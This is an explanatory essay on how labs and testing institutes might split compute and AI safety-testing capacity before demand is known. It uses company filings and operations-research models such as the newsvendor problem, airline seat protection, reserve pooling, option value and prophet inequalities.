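# Fixed or flexible: dividing compute and AI safety-testing capacity before future demand is known

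## What is being divided, and what makes a division rigid or flexible?

Compute is the processing power of AI chips over time. Developers use it to train AI models, to study and test them, and to run them for users. Testing capacity is the staff, compute, model access, time and prepared tests that an organisation needs to assess a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Both are scarce, and governments and companies have to commit much of them before they know which models will exist.

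A public institute that tests new models for danger must hire staff and book chips now to be ready next year, before it knows which models will arrive or what they will be able to do. It could sign for a fixed block of chips and recruit ten specialists in biological weapons, or hold the money back until it sees whether the next worrying ability is in biology or hacking. If it signs and the next worrying ability is in hacking, it has hired the wrong people. If it waits, the right people may have taken other jobs and the chips may have gone to someone else.

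Any division the institute makes before it knows demand is an *ex ante* allocation. A reserve is a narrower kind, in which the owner sets capacity aside for a stated future use and closes it to other uses until then. If managers can borrow the chips in any busy month, the institute has forecast its testing work but has not reserved capacity for it. The contents of the reserve also matter, because the parts of testing capacity are poor substitutes for one another. Chips are no help without access to the model, and three days of access before a release leaves time only for tests that already exist.

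### Amount, purpose and dates

A rigid allocation fixes its amount, purpose and dates in advance and makes them hard to change, while a flexible one lets capacity move between uses as needs become clear. Most real plans fix some of these things and leave others open. An institute that rents 1,000 chips for the whole of 2027 has fixed the amount and the dates, but it can still decide each week which tests to run. If it earmarks a tenth of its budget for tests of hacking ability, to spend whenever a suitable model appears, it has fixed the purpose but not the dates, and the amount changes with the budget.

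Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has committed to a decade of spending on compute but decides roughly day by day how to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists a contract under which Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, however much of the capacity it uses. In the podcast episode Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), the company's finance chief described daily meetings that allocate compute among model development, internal use and customers.

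That openness has limits. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how a lab should split its chips, draws on the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In that statement, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" but warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased infrastructure that suits them poorly. A contract's exit terms also matter, sometimes more than its stated length. Anthropic's deal for Nvidia chips with SpaceXAI, a rival developer, runs into 2029, but once the initial periods end in early 2027 either side can leave on 90 days' notice, which makes the deal closer to a rolling three-month commitment than one of several years.

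### Fixed quantities and fixed shares

An organisation can reserve compute for safety tests as a fixed quantity or as a fixed share of its total, and these give different amounts when the total grows. Suppose it has 100 units and reserves 10. If the total then doubles to 200, a commitment to a fixed quantity is still met by 10 units, which is now 5 percent of the total, while a commitment to a fixed share of 10 percent requires 20 units.

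Frontier labs' compute grows so quickly that the choice between reserving a fixed share and a fixed quantity matters more than most other details. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much compute after half a year. A fixed quantity's share of the total instead halves every six months, falling to a sixteenth of its starting level after two years. OpenAI's actual growth was close to this. Its computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A tenth of OpenAI's 2023 fleet, held as a fixed number of H100 equivalents, would have been about 0.6 percent of the fleet two years later. Compute spending has also grown quickly, by about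 four times a year at Anthropic and three times at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

How much a fixed reserve shrinks as a share of the total also depends on the unit it is written in. The electricity drawn by OpenAI's fleet rose between nine and ten times, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew faster than that because newer chips do more work per watt. A reserve written in megawatts would therefore have shrunk to about 1 percent of the total, rather than 0.6 percent, if its owner kept replacing old chips with new ones.

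Some commitments stated as percentages are in effect fixed amounts. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date to superintelligence alignment, the work of getting AI systems far more capable than people to behave as intended. Because the pledge covered only compute already secured, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more.

A true share requires someone to specify what it is a share of. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Ten percent of the total would have been $895 million, while ten percent of what remained after serving paying customers would have been $657 million. The need for tests also may not grow with the total. A lab that triples its compute to serve the same model to more people probably does not need three times as many tests of that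 model, but a fixed share would triple its testing compute.

### Lead times

This matters mainly because organisations usually can't buy capacity on the day they need it, or must pay extra to do so. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's report on the filing. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a purchase of Google's AI chips and expected the capacity to start coming online in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Waits are longer further back in the supply chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out, in discussing limits on chip production, that when existing factories already run at full capacity, extra orders may yield no extra chips for several years, because a new factory takes years and many billions of dollars to build.

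New data centres also need electricity, which can require grid connections, network upgrades and additional power stations, and the rules for connecting data centres to the grid are changing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their connection rules. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists among its risks that permits, lawsuits or supply problems could delay power connections.

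A buyer in a hurry can still find some compute. OpenAI did so in 2025, when demand exceeded its forecast, but it had to pay more for capacity at short notice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), and its adjusted gross margin for the year fell to 33 percent against a target of 46. Anthropic also reports that short-term compute typically costs more per unit. The size of the premium depends on the market, which may be changing. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) relayed an informal estimate that the world's capacity to serve AI output was growing three to four times a year and demand about ten times. By December, a headline carried on The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) referred to unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. One headline is weak evidence, but an institute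 that signed a long lease at the summer's prices could end up paying more than the market rate.

Money does less to shorten the other waits. Specialists who can judge whether a model's advice would really help someone make a pathogen are hard to find, and an institute may have to vet them before sensitive work can start. Access to an unreleased model requires the developer's agreement and a secure set-up in which outsiders can probe the model without leaking it. The developer may also not have finished training the model. Chips that arrive before the staff and the access cost money but can't yet be used for this testing.

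Long lead times are a problem because demand is hard to forecast. Rao, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026), says that small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes, and that the range becomes "really, really wide" one to two years out. For example, use that grows 10 percent a month is 5.6 times its starting level after 18 months, while use that grows 15 percent a month is 12.4 times. A planner who must order 18 months ahead and can't tell which rate will hold will be off by about a factor of two if they order for the wrong one. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) notes that Anthropic's purchases could err in either direction, leaving customers unserved if chips arrive late or chips idle if they arrive on time but the customers don't.

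### How the leading labs divide their compute

Gan describes three competing uses for a frontier lab's chips: serving customers, which means running finished models to answer questions or write code (called inference); capability research, which makes models more able; and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. Published figures separate customer use from research fairly well, but they mostly combine safety research with other research.

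Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion for inference, which puts research at close to three quarters of the total. The $5 billion figure is partly guesswork. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and another $1 billion a year for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years"; Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. The underlying documents also date from September 2024 and include a projection for the last quarter. Epoch later estimated that the split was roughly even by 2025. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports $19.18 billion of research and development, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. These accounts are compatible with Epoch's estimate but cannot confirm it, because neither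 heading measures compute alone.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Its registration statement, public since October 26, 2026, implies that paying customers accounted for at most 44 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. For all of 2025, Gan calculates a maximum of 38 percent, slightly below the 40 percent implied by an earlier Epoch AI estimate. That estimate relied on press reports, so the filing is more reliable. Some of the other 73 percent in 2026 went to running Claude for free users rather than to research. Tom's Hardware estimates that this cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and the company's own use of its models. All these figures measure spending, so they only roughly reflect chip-hours.

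Two of the leading labs shifted their split by roughly 20 percentage points within about a year, in opposite directions. If an outside body had built a plan around OpenAI's 2024 proportions, the plan would have been out of date by 2025.

The research portion also covers much more than training the models that are released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The runs that produced released models took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Much of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and unreleased models. This probably makes research compute easier to reallocate, because a lab can postpone a small experiment until next week, whereas a final run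 can occupy tens of thousands of chips for three months or more and is expensive to stop halfway. But it also makes a safety reserve harder to enforce, because many small experiments could plausibly count as either safety or capability work, and Gan notes that legitimate safety research can also advance capability.

### Allocation as a lever of governance

Governments could also influence the division from outside. Sastry and colleagues argued in February 2024 that compute suits regulation because it is physical, so officials can detect large clusters, count chips and deny them to particular users, and because only a few companies make the chips. They wrote that control over compute could give a government three abilities: to see who is building what (visibility), to make people follow rules (enforcement), and to influence which systems get built, when and by whom (allocation).

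Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a government "compute reserve". The authorities would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices and release them at a pace they judged safe, perhaps after a review every six months. In the example, they decide that progress is too fast, so they release half of what buyers ordered and hold the rest for at least another six months. The review dates are fixed, but the number of chips released is decided at each review. The reserve could rent out the chips it holds for graphics or less risky AI projects, which makes it more flexible than one that allows no other use. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether any such scheme would be desirable, and noted that anyone who stockpiles chips will see them lose value as better ones appear.

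That cost adds to one of two competing worries in planning ahead for AI testing or safety research. One is that a fixed plan may reserve the wrong thing. The institute then has chips its tests don't need, or experts in a danger that has receded, and too little for the needs that did arise. The other is that a flexible plan may never deliver the reserve. Next year's test has no customer and no launch date, so at each daily meeting some other use can have a good claim on the same chips, and testing can end up with nothing even if nobody decides against it. It is also hard to predict which use will crowd it out. Anthropic reports that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, yet paying customers' share of its compute fell over the year to mid-2026.

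## How much capacity should be set aside when future demand is unknown?

A testing institute that doesn't know future demand can decide how much capacity to reserve by weighing the harm of reserving too much against the harm of reserving too little. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller buys the day's papers in the morning, loses sales if they run out, and throws away any left at night. Unused evaluator time is also lost, because an institute can't save an idle week in March for a busy one in October. Arrow, Harris and Marschak gave the problem its modern form in *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951). They wanted it to cover "disposable reserves of manpower" and stand-by devices as well as shop goods, and thought a non-profit agency could use the same method if it put an approximate money value on its work.

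### One week too few, one week too many

Suppose an institute must decide now how many evaluator-weeks (one specialist's work for a week) to reserve for next year. It expects to need 100, with a standard deviation of 30. Its uncertainty follows a normal distribution, so there is about a two-in-three chance that it will need between 70 and 130. Each week it falls short causes a loss of c_u, perhaps because a model is released without a full test, and each idle week costs c_o, mostly in salary.

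The institute can find the right number by considering one week at a time. If it has already reserved q weeks, one more saves c_u when demand exceeds q and wastes c_o when it doesn't. The extra week is worth having as long as c_u × P(demand > q) is greater than c_o × P(demand ≤ q). The institute is less likely to use each added week than the one before, so eventually the two sides become equal, and it should stop there. Rearranging that condition gives the newsvendor rule:

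P(demand ≤ q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

If being a week short costs nine times as much as leaving a week idle, the right-hand side is 0.9, so the institute should reserve enough to cover demand with 90 percent probability. If demand is normally distributed, that means reserving about 138 weeks, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

If an idle week counts as 1 and a missing week as 9, the expected penalty is about 53 with 138 weeks in reserve and about 120 with 100. The larger reserve still looks wasteful most of the time, because on average about 40 of its weeks go unused and the institute runs short in only one year in ten. A manager who cared mainly about keeping staff busy would cut it back towards 100, and in experiments people do tend to order too close to average demand.

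The answer depends heavily on c_u, which is very hard to estimate for a missed safety test. Arrow and colleagues accepted that planners outside commerce can estimate the harm from a shortage only broadly. But they pointed out that planners who skip the estimate and pick an acceptable chance of running out still make that judgement implicitly. An institute that aims to meet demand in nine years out of ten is acting as if a missing week does nine times as much harm as an idle one. If it aims for 99 years in 100, the implied factor is 99.

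A half-finished test may also be worth little more than no test, in which case the harm from a shortage doesn't rise steadily with each missing week. Arrow and colleagues allowed for this with a penalty that is the same for a shortage of any size. Suppose the penalty equals the cost of 500 reserved weeks, and the institute pays for every reserved week whether it uses it or not. Another week is then worth reserving if it lowers the chance of a shortage by more than 1 in 500, and the best reserve is about 158 weeks.

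Less predictable demand also calls for a larger reserve when shortages cost more than idleness. If they cost nine times as much, the institute needs 119 weeks when the standard deviation of demand is 15 weeks and 158 when it is 45. *Stochastic AI Model Placement for AI-and-RAN Coexistence in 6G Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern in a planning model for mobile-network sites, where AI services share chips with the network's own processing. When the standard deviation of the network's demand rose from 15 to 45 percent of the mean, the operator had to hold 38 chip slices for the network instead of 29.

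### Protecting capacity for later, more valuable work

Often an institute already has the capacity and must decide how much to hold back from people who ask early. Airlines faced this problem in the early 1970s. BOAC, now British Airways, had begun selling cheaper tickets to passengers who booked at least 21 days ahead, and it couldn't sell those seats later at full fare. According to *Revenue Management*, a survey of the field by McGill and van Ryzin, the airline could not simply reserve a fixed percentage of seats for full-fare passengers on every flight, because booking behaviour varied too much with the route, season and time of day.

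Ken Littlewood of BOAC proposed a different rule in *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (1972, reprinted 2005). An airline should accept a discount booking as long as it brings in more than the airline could expect from holding the seat for a full-fare passenger. *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) derives the rule one seat at a time. If x seats remain, selling one at a discount earns the discount fare for certain, while refusing earns the full fare only if at least x full-fare passengers turn up later. The airline should therefore hold y seats for full-fare passengers, where the chance that full-fare demand exceeds y equals the discount fare divided by the full fare.

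The institute's early requests might be routine retests of models already in use, and its later ones urgent tests of new models. Suppose an urgent week is worth four times as much as a routine one, and urgent demand again has a mean of 100 weeks and a standard deviation of 30. The institute should then reserve about 120 weeks, which urgent demand has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. With 200 weeks in total, it can promise 80 to routine work in January and must then refuse further routine requests. This follows from the newsvendor rule. Turning away an urgent test because a routine one got there first loses 4 − 1 = 3, and an idle week loses the 1 that routine work would have brought, so the reserve should have a 3/(3 + 1) = 75 percent chance of covering urgent demand. If routine work is instead worth three quarters as much as urgent work, the institute should reserve only about 80 weeks,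 which is less than it expects to need.

Littlewood's rule assumes that the less valuable requests come first, that the two kinds of demand are independent, and that the rule itself doesn't change demand. Van Ryzin and Talluri consider the last assumption a weakness even for airlines, since some passengers who would have paid full fare will buy a cheap ticket if they can. An institute could have a similar problem if evaluators who can't get time for routine work start describing it as urgent.

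The institute also has to decide how much capacity to protect once urgent work begins. Suppose an urgent test uses 40 of the 120 protected weeks in February. An airline would normally protect the remaining 80, which makes sense if the institute's forecast already included the February test. The institute could instead restore the protection to 120, which makes sense if a busy February gives no information about the rest of the year. If a busy February is a sign of a busy year, even 120 may be too few. Recalculating the protection during the year helps. McGill and van Ryzin describe a 1976 simulation by Mayer in which Littlewood's simple rule, applied more than once before departure, did as well as a more complex method that allowed discount and full-fare requests to arrive in any order.

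Airlines have good evidence that this kind of calculation increases revenue. American Airlines first set aside a fixed share of the seats on each flight for discount fares, then found that flights differed too much and built a system to set the number for each flight. It estimated that its methods for managing fares and seats brought in an extra $1.4 billion over three years from about 1988. But a large airline makes these decisions on thousands of flights a day, so it can learn from its errors and needs to be right only on average. A testing institute may see only a few dozen important releases a year, and one bad miss could outweigh everything it had saved.

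*Solver-Free and Cost-Aware Online Scheduling of AI Data Center Tasks* (2026) compares ways of scheduling one day's work at an AI data centre. One scheduler reserved chips for high-priority tasks and started all of them on time. Another reserved none, so earlier work filled the chips and seven high-priority tasks started 5 to 32 minutes late. Both schedulers were given the exact arrival times of the high-priority tasks, which a testing institute never has.

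### Sharing a reserve

Suppose two test teams each expect to need 100 weeks, with a standard deviation of 30. If each keeps its own reserve at 90 percent cover, they hold about 277 weeks in total. If they share a reserve, their combined demand has a mean of 200 weeks and a standard deviation of less than 60, because one team may be quiet when the other is busy. If their demands are independent, the standard deviation is √(30² + 30²), or about 42.4, and the shared reserve is 200 + 1.28 × 42.4, or about 254 weeks. The teams then hold 8 percent less, and their expected cost falls from about 105 to 74.

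Eppen (1979), in *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, worked out the general case for normally distributed demand. When n demands are equal and independent, separate reserves have √n times the expected cost of a shared one, so four teams that merge their reserves halve their expected cost. The result also affects the size of fixed shares. An institute that takes on a second lab's models needs about 84 percent more reserve, rather than twice as much, if the two labs' demands are independent.

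Sharing saves less when the two teams' demands rise together. If their demands have a correlation of 0.5, the shared reserve has to be about 267 weeks. If the correlation is perfect, the reserve has to be 277 weeks, and sharing saves nothing. Demands could easily rise together in AI testing, because a lab may hurry out a new model when a rival releases one, and then both teams are busy in the same month. The problem may not show up in annual totals, since the two teams' annual demands might be nearly independent even if their busiest weeks coincide.

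Sharing also saves less when very large demands are fairly likely. Bimpikis and Markakis, in *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, replaced the normal curve with distributions in which extreme values are much more common. An estimate they cite for book sales at Amazon implies that merging four reserves would cut the cost by about a fifth, rather than by half. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI tests, but a single model with an unfamiliar ability could plausibly need many times the usual amount of testing.

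### How much flexibility is enough?

The two teams can share a reserve only if each can do the other's work, and a specialist in pathogens usually can't test a model's hacking ability. Training everyone to do everything would be slow and expensive. Jordan and Graves found in *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (1991; journal version 1995) that car makers could get most of the benefit of full flexibility with much less of it.

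Jordan and Graves simulated ten factories and ten car models. Each factory could build 100 units, and demand for each car averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 40, which was typical of the industry's forecasting errors. Expected sales were 853 when each factory could build only its own car, and 954 when every factory could build every car. Jordan and Graves then let each factory build just one extra car, so that the links between factories and cars formed a single ring. Factory 2 could also build the first car, factory 3 the second, and so on, with factory 1 building the tenth. Expected sales were then 950, which achieved about 96 percent of the possible gain with 10 added links instead of 90.

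The arrangement mattered as much as the number of links. When the factories formed five separate pairs, again with two cars per factory, expected sales reached only 896. A busy factory in a pair can shift work only to its partner, whereas spare capacity in a ring can relieve a shortage on the far side because each factory in between takes over some of its neighbour's work. Jordan and Graves found much the same in a case based on General Motors data, where six well-chosen links gave 94 percent of the benefit of 110 links.

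An institute could copy the ring by training each team in one neighbouring field. Biologists might learn to run chemistry tests, chemists might learn to run a third kind, and so on, until the last team learns to run biology tests. This seems more realistic than full flexibility, but the car results probably overstate how much an institute would gain, because factories in the simulation switched between cars without losing output and managers saw demand before they set production. An evaluator working in a second field may be slower and miss more. As with sharing, the benefit falls when all demands rise together.

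A test needs compute and model access as well as staff, so cross-training helps only if staff are the bottleneck. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, based on work by Graves and Tomlin, show how shortages at different stages can add up. In their example, the first stage is 50 units short in half of all cases and the second stage is 50 short in the other half. Each stage alone has an expected shortage of 25, but the whole chain is always 50 short. Similarly, an institute that lacked enough evaluators in one half of the year and enough secure compute in the other would be constrained all year, even if each department's average shortage looked tolerable.

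### When the probabilities are unknown

All these calculations need a probability for each level of demand, and even short-term forecasts can get those badly wrong. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) tested 24-hour-ahead forecasts for a cluster of 448 AI chips. After use of the cluster rose in mid-May, one model's ranges, which should have contained the outcome 90 percent of the time, contained it only 63.4 percent of the time. Continually adjusting the ranges based on recent errors raised this to 87.3 percent. Similarly, the institute's reserve of 138 weeks would cover demand only about 61 percent of the time if mean demand turned out to be 130 rather than 100. Because the institute plans once a year, it would have few chances to correct the reserve.

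In 1958 the economist Herbert Scarf proposed a rule for planners who know only the mean and the standard deviation. For each possible reserve, the planner works out the highest expected cost that any distribution with that mean and standard deviation could produce, then chooses the reserve for which this worst case is least bad. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give the solution. If μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and η = c_u / (c_u + c_o), then unless η is very low the best reserve is

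μ + (σ/2) × (2η − 1) / √(η(1 − η))

With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 30 and η = 0.9, this comes to 100 + 15 × 0.8/0.3 = 140 weeks. The worst case for that reserve is a 90 percent chance of needing 90 weeks and a 10 percent chance of needing 190, which leaves the reserve either 50 weeks too large or 50 weeks too small. Its expected cost is then 90, the highest that any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can produce, compared with about 53 under the normal curve.

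It may seem surprising that giving up the normal curve adds only two weeks. The two rules stay fairly close until shortages become very costly:

| Cost of a missing week relative to an idle one | Reserve with normal demand | Reserve under Scarf's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 120 | 117 |
| 9 | 138 | 140 |
| 19 | 149 | 162 |
| 99 | 170 | 248 |
| 999 | 193 | 574 |

Critics object that the worst case is often unrealistic, since real demand rarely takes one of exactly two values, and that guarding against it can do badly in more likely conditions. Das and colleagues reply that the size of the order matters more than the strange distribution used to derive it. They show that Scarf's quantity is also optimal for a particular smooth, heavy-tailed distribution. When they mixed a small amount of heavy-tailed demand into an ordinary distribution, the cautious order did better than the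 order optimized for the ordinary distribution alone, at least where shortages were very costly. This matters for tests of catastrophic dangers, where a planner might well set the cost ratio at 99 or more. At that ratio, the assumed shape of demand changes the reserve by almost half, and these tests also have the least historical data for estimating that shape.

Scarf's rule still needs a mean and a standard deviation, and neither rule can handle demand for a kind of test that nobody has thought of. The institute has no past demand to estimate from and doesn't know what kind of specialist to hire. Airlines have a milder version of this problem with rare itineraries. McGill and van Ryzin note that the chance of any one of them being booked, estimated from past bookings, is near zero, although together they bring in important revenue. The only recourse, they write, is to group these itineraries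 and estimate how often any of them is booked. An institute could likewise count how often new kinds of test have appeared and how many weeks each took, then reserve a fixed amount of capacity without deciding in advance which tests it is for. It would still have to guess which skills to hire and assume that future surprises will take about as much capacity as past ones.

A small change in the guess can greatly change even that reserve. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new kind of test will appear next year and need 1,000 weeks, and that otherwise the institute will need no reserve. If a missing week still costs nine times as much as an idle one, every reserve from 0 to 1,000 weeks has the same expected cost. At 11 percent the institute should reserve all 1,000 weeks, and at 9 percent it should reserve none. No institute has a record long enough to tell 9 percent from 11, so the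 institute may do better to keep the money until it knows more, provided it can still buy the capacity then.

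## What is gained and lost by deciding later?

An organisation that hasn't yet committed its capacity can act on what it learns in the meantime, and economists have a way to value that freedom. Suppose a lab's safety team has 100 units of compute and two possible approaches to the same problem. Only one works, and nobody knows yet which, but each is equally likely. The work is worth the square root of the units spent on the right approach, and units spent on the wrong one achieve nothing.

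If the team has to commit today, its best choice is to put 50 units into each approach. That yields a value of √50, or 7.07, whichever approach works. Putting all 100 units into one approach would yield 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 5 on average. If the team can wait until it knows which approach works, it can spend all 100 units there and get 10. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces that value by more than 29 percent.

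### What a commitment gives up

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, as did Claude Henry in the same year. Their subject was the environment. A landowner who develops a tract of land can't undo it, and so loses the chance to act on anything they later learn about what the land was worth untouched. An irreversible commitment has to earn enough to cover that loss as well as its ordinary costs. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in two periods. If A and B are the later values of preserving and developing the land, and E is the average over possible futures, then

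option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The first term is what the owner can expect if they choose after learning, and the second is what they can expect if they choose using only averages. The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore what they learn. It doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. For the safety team, the difference is 10 − 7.07 = 2.93.

That figure leaves out the value lost by waiting. If that loss is 20 percent, a team that waits gets 8 if it learns which approach works and 5.66 if it doesn't, so learning is worth 2.34 to a team that has already waited. But waiting beats committing today by only 0.93, and this is the number a team needs when deciding whether to wait. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a measure of this second kind for business investment, and Fisher treated it as equivalent to his own. *On option values in environmental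 and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the two measures.

Waiting is also less useful when the evidence it brings is weak. Suppose that after waiting, the team has only a test result that picks the right approach 80 percent of the time. It should then put about 94 units into the favoured approach and 6 into the other. That split is worth 8.25 on average, so waiting is better than deciding now only if the delay reduces the value by less than 14 percent. If the result is right 60 percent of the time, the limit falls to 2 percent.

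Expecting to learn which approach works can also raise or lower the amount an organisation should set aside. Suppose each reserved unit reduces the value of product work by 1, and the safety work is worth 20 times the square root of the units spent on the right approach. A team that will never learn which approach works should reserve 50 units, while one that will learn in time should reserve 100, because each unit will do more good. Now suppose the team is trying to reduce a harm, and the remaining harm is 5,000 divided by the units spent on the right approach. Without learning, it should reserve 100 units. With learning, it should reserve only about 71, because it no longer has to divide its reserve between both approaches.

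Economists have argued over how common the second pattern is. The 1974 results cover all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise linearly. Later work suggested that the case for holding back often fails when the amount is divisible and returns diminish. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that this work mistook sufficient conditions for necessary ones, and that the true exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. That may be true of land and factories, but a reserve meant to limit harm looks closer to an exception. Its planners should therefore check how its benefits change with its size before assuming that uncertainty calls for a bigger one.

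There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis for environmental policy, cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 percent of what respondents would pay for cleaner water.

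### How much a fixed plan loses

An institute can also start work now and leave the later steps open. Suppose it has ten days of access to a model and three equally valuable tests. Test A takes either two or six days, test B always takes eight, and test C takes either four or nine, with even odds for A and C. The institute learns how long a test takes only by running it, and an unfinished test has no value. If it must fix the order in advance, it can finish at most 1.5 tests on average, for example by running A and then B. If it can choose the second test after finishing A, it can run B when eight days remain and C when four remain, which raises the average to 1.75.

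The example rescales one from *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008). That paper defines the adaptivity gap as the largest possible ratio between what the best adaptive plan achieves and what the best fixed order achieves. It proves that the gap is at most 4 for this kind of problem, improving on the bound of 7 in the 2004 version, so the best fixed order always achieves at least a quarter of what the best adaptive plan does. *Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) shows that the gap is at least 1.37, so its true value is between 1.37 and 4.

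The theorem assumes that the planner knows the value of every job and the probability of every length, that the lengths are independent, and that nobody can cancel a job once it has started. Independence is doubtful for AI tests, since if a model is awkward to run, all of its tests will probably overrun. Both plans also have the same ten days, so the theorem covers how to use a reserve but not how large it should be.

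Fixed orders do worse when a missed deadline forfeits everything, as it might if a regulator accepted only a complete report. Barak and Talgam-Cohen put the gap in that case between 2 and 8.47. They also found that even checking the remaining time once can raise the value of the best plan by up to 69 percent, though it will often add much less.

The guarantee disappears once jobs cost money to run. A test that costs 90 and is worth 100 gains the institute 10 if it finishes and loses 90 if it doesn't, and an institute that follows a fixed order will sometimes start such a test too late. Barak, Berlin and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Knapsack with Costs*, found that the gap between fixed and flexible plans grows without limit as the jobs' net gain shrinks relative to their cost. Letting the planner stop early doesn't prevent this. But a fixed order comes within a constant factor of full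 flexibility if the planner skips any job that has less than a set minimum time remaining. An institute could publish its order of tests in January, with the minimum number of days that must remain to start each one, and never reorder the list.

A related result, the prophet inequality, compares a fixed rule with perfect foresight. Suppose the institute has one free team, and developers offer it models one at a time. It can judge what each test would be worth when the offer arrives, but it must accept or decline before seeing the next one. Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston proved in the 1970s that the institute can get, on average, at least half the value it would get if it foresaw every offer. Ester Samuel-Cahn later showed that it can achieve this by setting a single threshold in advance and accepting the first test worth more than that.

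Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality*, gives a short proof. Let M be the value of the best offer, t the threshold, and p the chance that at least one offer beats t. If the institute accepts the first offer above t, then

average value ≥ p × t + (1 − p) × (E[M] − t)

The first part is the minimum the institute gets whenever it accepts an offer. The second part is the extra value above the threshold t. The team has at least a 1 − p chance of still being free when any given offer arrives, and the average excesses of all the offers over t add up to at least E[M] − t. If the institute sets t at half of E[M], the two parts sum to half of E[M] whatever p is.

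No rule can guarantee more than half of what perfect foresight would get on average. Suppose the first offer is certainly worth 1, and the second is worth 100 with a 1 percent chance and otherwise nothing. The institute gets 1 on average whether it takes the first offer or waits for the second, while perfect foresight would get 1.99. *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally* (2018) shows that the institute can guarantee half without knowing the probabilities, by setting the threshold at the highest value in one past sample of offers, as long as the new offers come from the same distributions.

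The guarantee of half also requires the values to be independent and never negative. Suppose instead that each new model is equally likely to be twice as important to test as the last one or to have no importance, in which case no later model matters either. In a series of ten models where the first is worth 1, every possible rule yields 1 on average and perfect foresight yields 5.5. With more models, the ratio grows without limit. Successive AI models are clearly related to one another, so an institute can't rely on the guarantee.

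### Plans for people who disagree about the odds

Sometimes planners can't agree on any probabilities, or don't trust the ones they have. They can then compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the future that in fact arrives. Minimax regret, a rule from the early 1950s, picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose an institute is choosing between three reserves, and testing may prove easy or hard:

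| Plan | Loss if easy | Loss if hard | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reserve | 0 | 50 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Large reserve | 15 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Small reserve that can expand late | 3 | 15 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The expandable plan has the lowest worst regret, although it isn't the best plan in either future. Its advantage depends on how well late expansion works. If its loss in the hard case rises from 15 to 20, its worst regret equals the large reserve's, and beyond 20 the rule favours the large reserve. If each extra month of waiting for staff and chips adds 2 to the loss, a three-month delay raises it to 21, which is enough for the rule to favour the large reserve.

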